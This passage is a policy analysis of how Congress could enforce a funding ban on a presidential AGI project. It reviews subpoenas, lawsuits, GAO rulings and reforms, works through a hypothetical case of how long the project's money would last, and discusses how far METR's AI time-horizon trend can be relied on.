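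Committees, which the opposition will run from January, can subpoena officials and documents. If an official refuses, the committee's chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt, but the department works for the president. The chamber can also sue, but that takes a long time, as the McGahn case showed. Craig (2026), in *Congress Must Assert Enforceable Powers to Check a Rogue Executive*, points to inherent contempt, the power of each house to punish people itself. Neither house has used it since the 1930s, and an attempt by House staff to arrest a cabinet member would itself be a crisis.

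A committee investigating an AGI project should probably start with the companies involved. A cloud provider has its own copies of the contract and the electricity bills, and often has records of when the chips were in use. It also has shareholders and other customers to think about, so it has more reason to answer a subpoena than a White House aide who expects a pardon.

If everything else fails, Congress can still impeach the president. The House impeached Trump in 2019 over the withheld Ukraine aid, and the Senate acquitted him. Conviction takes 67 Senate votes, so Democrats would need 13 Republicans if they end up with 54 seats.

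### Should courts play a larger role?

Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor who was OMB's general counsel under President Biden, argues in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* that judges could safely stay out of spending disputes as long as Congress was willing to punish agencies that defied it. He thinks this no longer holds, because the president has repeatedly overridden Congress's decisions and Congress has done almost nothing about it.

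Courts are the obvious way to enforce a funding limit, and legal scholars such as Gillian Metzger have argued for a larger judicial role. Their case has become stronger since 2025. A spending law still binds the president when the president's party controls Congress, and lawsuits have produced results that Congress didn't. A court made OMB put its apportionments back online, and an appeals court has largely upheld an order against the 2025 grant freeze.

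Bagenstos accepts that courts should help people who depend on federal grants, but he doubts that courts can solve the larger problem. Many violations injure nobody who can sue. Spending disputes also involve changing circumstances, and he thinks Congress and the president can resolve such disputes better by bargaining than judges can by ruling. Jonathan Cedarbaum worries in The Regulatory Review that going to court may increase the power of judges as much as it increases Congress's control over spending.

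Bagenstos's point about standing applies fully to a ban on AGI training, but his point about bargaining seems weaker there than in most spending disputes. A judge would have to decide whether the agency paid for a training run above the threshold and whether a law allowed it, which is much simpler than deciding how fast an agency should hand out research grants.

Cedarbaum's warning is serious here because a court that agreed to hear the House's case would also have to consider the president's claim that the commander in chief may build a military AI despite the ban. If the Supreme Court accepted that claim, its ruling would bind every later Congress, whereas a bad budget deal lasts about a year. The House should therefore choose its first case carefully. Spending on a training run that a recent law plainly forbids would be a much better test than a dispute over how soldiers use a model in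 battle.

### Reforms

Congress could pass a law that lets either house sue over spending Congress has forbidden and requires the courts to handle the case quickly. A similar law, passed in 1997, let the House challenge the government's plans for the 2000 census before a special panel of judges, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The Court decided the dispute in January 1999, less than a year after the House sued.

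Such a law would settle whether Congress has authorized the House to sue, but the courts would still decide whether the House has standing. Even 11 months is long enough for three training runs, so the law should require judges to rule within days on whether to halt payments during the case. Congress couldn't safely make payments stop automatically whenever one house sued, because that would look like the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. The right to sue would also be of little use while the president's allies controlled both houses.

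Congress could also give private citizens a reason to sue to enforce a funding limit. The False Claims Act lets someone who knows that a company has defrauded the government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court has held that this reward is enough to give them standing. If Congress extended the law to companies that knowingly bill for a banned training run, an engineer at a cloud company would have a good reason to come forward. But the Justice Department can usually persuade a court to dismiss these cases, so Congress would have to restrict that power.

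Bagenstos proposes a simpler change for safety money that the president withholds. Congress could state that the chance of winning damages later in the Court of Federal Claims does not stop an ordinary court from ordering an agency to restore a grant now. Congress could also take OMB out of the process by writing the release dates into the law. If it appropriated $600 million for testing, for example, it could make $150 million available on the first day of each quarter.

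The rule that OMB must publish its apportionments also needs fixing. After OMB lost in court, it began issuing apportionments that barred agencies from spending money until it had approved a separate "spending plan", according to Super. More litigation forced OMB to publish the final plans, but not the demands it had made of agencies before approving them. Congress could make any condition OMB puts on money take effect only once OMB has published it or, for a classified programme, sent it to the appropriations committees.

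Bagenstos thinks reforms like this are too weak, because Congress already knew about the worst violations and did little. That is true of the pocket rescissions, which the president announced himself. A secret AGI project is different, because members can't refuse to fund something they haven't heard of.

The last group of reforms would penalize individuals. Eloise Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown, supports fining officials who break the Impoundment Control Act, which currently carries no fines. She would also require the government to say whether each breach of the Antideficiency Act deserved a criminal investigation. But the president's appointees would probably have to collect the fines and run the investigations. Super thinks many employees already assume that the Justice Department will ignore what they do, and that Trump will pardon them before he leaves office.

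Congress could penalize violations without relying on a prosecutor by cutting off the salaries of political appointees at any agency that pays for a banned training run. To avoid the problem in *Lovett*, the law could not name individuals. The penalty would still depend on payroll staff obeying the law.

Penalties for companies look more promising. The government can already reclaim money that its officials had no authority to pay, so the next administration could bill a company that took $6 billion for an illegal project. Congress could give the government ten years to collect and bar the company from federal contracts in the meantime. The company's lawyers, whom the president can't fire, would then have a strong reason to advise it to refuse the work.

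## A worked case: Congress cuts off the money and the project continues

How much a slow ruling matters depends on how long an AGI project can keep going without new money. In this hypothetical case, an agency spends $40 billion a year on an AGI project. Congress bans further funding from 1 October 2027, and the president orders the work to continue.

### The assumptions

The project rents all its computing power. At the prices assumed earlier, $35 billion a year pays for about 2.9 gigawatts. Security, testing and inspection cost another $3.5 billion, and 1,000 technical staff cost $1.5 billion. The total is $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day.

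Congress has drafted the ban badly, providing that "none of the funds made available by this Act may be obligated" for the project. Because the ban covers obligations but not payments, the agency can keep paying for whatever it ordered before October. It can also sign new contracts with money from earlier laws.

The other assumptions are:

- The agency renews its computing contract for 12 months every 1 January. Agencies can generally use one year's money for a 12-month service contract that runs into the next fiscal year, so the current contract covers computing until 31 December.
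- The department has $8 billion of two-year research money left from the fiscal 2027 law. That is as much as the Pentagon identified for military pay in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
- The Pentagon's transfer ceiling is still $6 billion, and the president uses all of it for the project.
- The cloud company keeps the chips running for 90 days without pay.
- The project always uses all 2.9 gigawatts, and each training run takes 100 days.
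- No private investor or donor helps, the president's lawyers don't claim an emergency exception, and no official or court stops the work.

### How long the money lasts

Dividing each amount by $110 million a day gives the number of days it adds.

| Source | Amount | Days added | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract already signed | $8.8bn | 80 | Yes, because the ban doesn't cover payments |
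| Leftover research money | $8bn | 73 | Probably, because it comes from an earlier law |
| Transfers | $6bn | 55 | No, because Congress has denied the money |
| Unpaid computing | $8.6bn | 79 | No, because the company expects payment later |
| **Total** | **$31.4bn** | **287** | |

The contract keeps the chips running for 92 days but extends the project by only 80, because the agency still has to pay its staff, guards and testers from other money. For the same reason, the unpaid computing extends the project by fewer than 90 days.

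The project could run lawfully for about 153 days, until 1 March 2028. If the president also used the transfer authority and the company worked unpaid, it would last until mid-July. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Days on lawful money | Days on all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 287 |
| The company works unpaid for 180 days | 153 | 366 |
| The department has $16 billion left over | 226 | 360 |
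| The computing contract ended on 30 September | 73 | 207 |
| The agency renewed the contract on 30 September | 392 | 526 |

For a project that rents computing at full scale, the contract's renewal date matters most. An agency that expected a cutoff could have set its renewals for late September from the start, so that each year's money paid for computing through the whole next fiscal year.

### The legal and technical timetables

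METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 1.3 times as long after 45 days, the time Congress has to consider a rescission, and about 10 times as long after a year.

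GAO's decisions in 2025 and 2026 took from four days, for the September 2026 pocket rescission, to almost 20 months. A decision about energy grants for schools took four months. The senior Democrats on the two budget committees asked GAO on 31 March 2025 to examine the orders that had delayed the grants, and GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) found on 31 July that the department had broken the law.

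GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) is the closest match to the hypothetical case because it concerned possible overspending. Two Democratic appropriators requested the review in July 2025, according to Traders Union, a financial website. GAO ruled on 4 June 2026, eight months after the fiscal year had ended, and could conclude only that the department should report a violation if it had spent more than Congress provided.

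Some GAO decisions took much longer. *Application of the Antideficiency Act* came out in November 2026, almost 20 months after the presidential message it examined. In early 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency decided to end a programme with more than $1.5 billion in grants. GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* found in October 2026 that the agency had illegally withheld the money. By then Congress had cancelled the part of it that the agency had not yet committed.

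Lawsuits varied just as much in speed and outcome. Judge Cobb protected the housing grants within five days of the president's message, but the foreign aid groups sued in February 2025 and lost at the Supreme Court in late September. Freking reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected the courts to make the final decision on the 2026 pocket rescission.

The table applies some of these delays to the hypothetical project, assuming that GAO or a court starts work on 1 October. The last column shows how much METR's measure would have grown by each date if the trend continued.

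| Date | Law and money | The project | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2027 | GAO rules, if it is as fast as on the 2026 pocket rescission | It has just started a training run | 1.0 times |
| 31 December | The computing contract ends | The run is 92% complete | 1.8 times |
| 31 January 2028 | GAO rules, if it takes as long as on the school grants | It finished a model on 8 January | 2.2 times |
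| 1 March | The lawful money runs out | Its next run is half complete | 2.6 times |
| Mid-April | The company receives its last payment | It finishes another model | 3.5 times |
| Mid-May | The Supreme Court acts, if the case moves like the foreign aid one | A third run is under way | 4 times |
| Mid-July | The company switches off the chips | The third run is two weeks from completion | 6 times |
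| August | GAO rules, if it takes as long as on the Energy Department's spending | The project has stopped | 7–8 times |
| May 2029 | GAO rules, if it takes as long as in its slowest case | The project has stopped | 45 times |

GAO could probably rule quickly because the president has openly ordered the work to continue, but its ruling wouldn't force the project to stop.

Routine reporting would come even later. GAO published its compilation of fiscal 2025 Antideficiency Act reports on 30 April 2026. On the same schedule, the compilation covering this project's violations would appear in April 2029, nine months after the chips were turned off.

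### What the METR measure does not show

METR's trend is based on successive models from the leading AI companies, which keep adding chips, so it doesn't predict what a single project could achieve with fixed computing power, even if the president were trying to keep it running. A project that couldn't buy new hardware would probably fall behind the trend.

A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's earlier data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. It finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that time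 horizons have grown exponentially.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the task lengths. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, task lengths would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 in a year.

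The measure also rests largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to test next is a large part of AI research, so a project with excellent coding models could still depend heavily on its human researchers.

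Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger in everyday work. He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which is almost 27 hours in a projection of METR's scores to September 2026, but about 12 minutes in data from inside OpenAI and 9 in data from inside Google. Part of the gap may come from the projection, which Naam derives from a different index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, his figures are a good reason not to treat a tenfold rise on METR's tests as a tenfold rise in useful research.

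None of these measures shows when a model becomes AGI or becomes dangerous. Congress can probably judge how much a delay matters better by counting the training runs the project can finish before it has to stop.

### If the project owns its data centres

Suppose instead that the agency, with $40 billion a year, had spent $75 billion on construction over two years. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would have built 1.5 gigawatts, about half the computing power of the rented project. The ban stops further construction, but running the finished site costs only about $3 billion a year, or about $8 million a day: $1.05 billion a year for electricity, $1.5 billion for staff, and $450 million for guards and repairs.

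The $8 billion of leftover research money would cover that for two years and eight months, but it would last the rented project only 73 days. Ownership therefore changes how long the money lasts more than any assumption in the earlier table does.

The owned project would reach a time limit before it ran out of money, because its research money can't fund new commitments after 30 September 2028. Before that date, the agency could probably sign 12-month contracts for electricity and contractor staff, which would carry the project to September 2029. The project could run for two years without transferring funds or leaving a supplier unpaid, which is long enough for seven training runs. Even GAO's slowest decision would come while the site was still running.

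To stop this project quickly, Congress would need to enact the limit suggested earlier on the use of government computers. Even that might not work, because the people who control the site's electricity and entrances work for the president.

### If the project rents and the payments stop

A cloud company can rent its chips to other customers soon after a bill goes unpaid. If the company refuses to work on credit and the president doesn't use the transfer authority, the project that rents chips stops on 1 March, partway through its second run.

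The managers could avoid this by shrinking the project. If they kept the same staff but rented only half a gigawatt from January, the annual cost would fall to about $8.1 billion. The leftover research money would then last until about the end of October 2028, though the project would have only a sixth of its former computing power.

Stopping the payments also wouldn't delete the models. The government would still have the one it finished in January and could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

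### Clauses and warning signs

If the ban had included the first four clauses below, and the agency and the company had obeyed them, the rented project would have stopped around 30 October instead of in mid-July.

Clauses:

- Ban money from being "obligated or expended", and make the agency end existing contracts within 30 days. The chips would go off two months before the contract expired.
- Cover money from "this or any other Act, whenever enacted". This removes the leftover research money, which was worth 73 days.
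- Apply the ban despite any power to transfer money. This removes any argument for using the $6 billion, which was worth 55 days.
- Forbid any later payment for work done after the ban, and bar a company that continues from federal contracts. This makes it much riskier to work unpaid, although a later Congress could still change the law and pay.
- Ban the project from using government-owned computers. For the project with its own site, this could save almost two years.
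- Require every large AI computing contract to end by 30 September, so that none can outlast the year's funding.

Warning signs:

- The agency moves its contract renewal to late September while Congress is debating a ban. In the hypothetical case, that could add 239 days.
- OMB ties the release of a research account to a separate spending plan. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counted 182 apportionments that included such plans in the past year.
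- The agency's budget documents list amounts as "enacted" that Congress did not enact, as the Energy Department's did for fiscal 2025.
- Another account starts paying the project's bills. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the Interior Department used park entrance fees for rubbish collection that annual appropriations normally fund, and GAO found this illegal, according to Roll Call.
- The agency stops answering GAO's questions. In GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025), GAO got no reply and relied on sworn testimony, court cases and public spending data.
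- A data centre that the project rented keeps drawing full power after the last payment, and the company can't name another customer.
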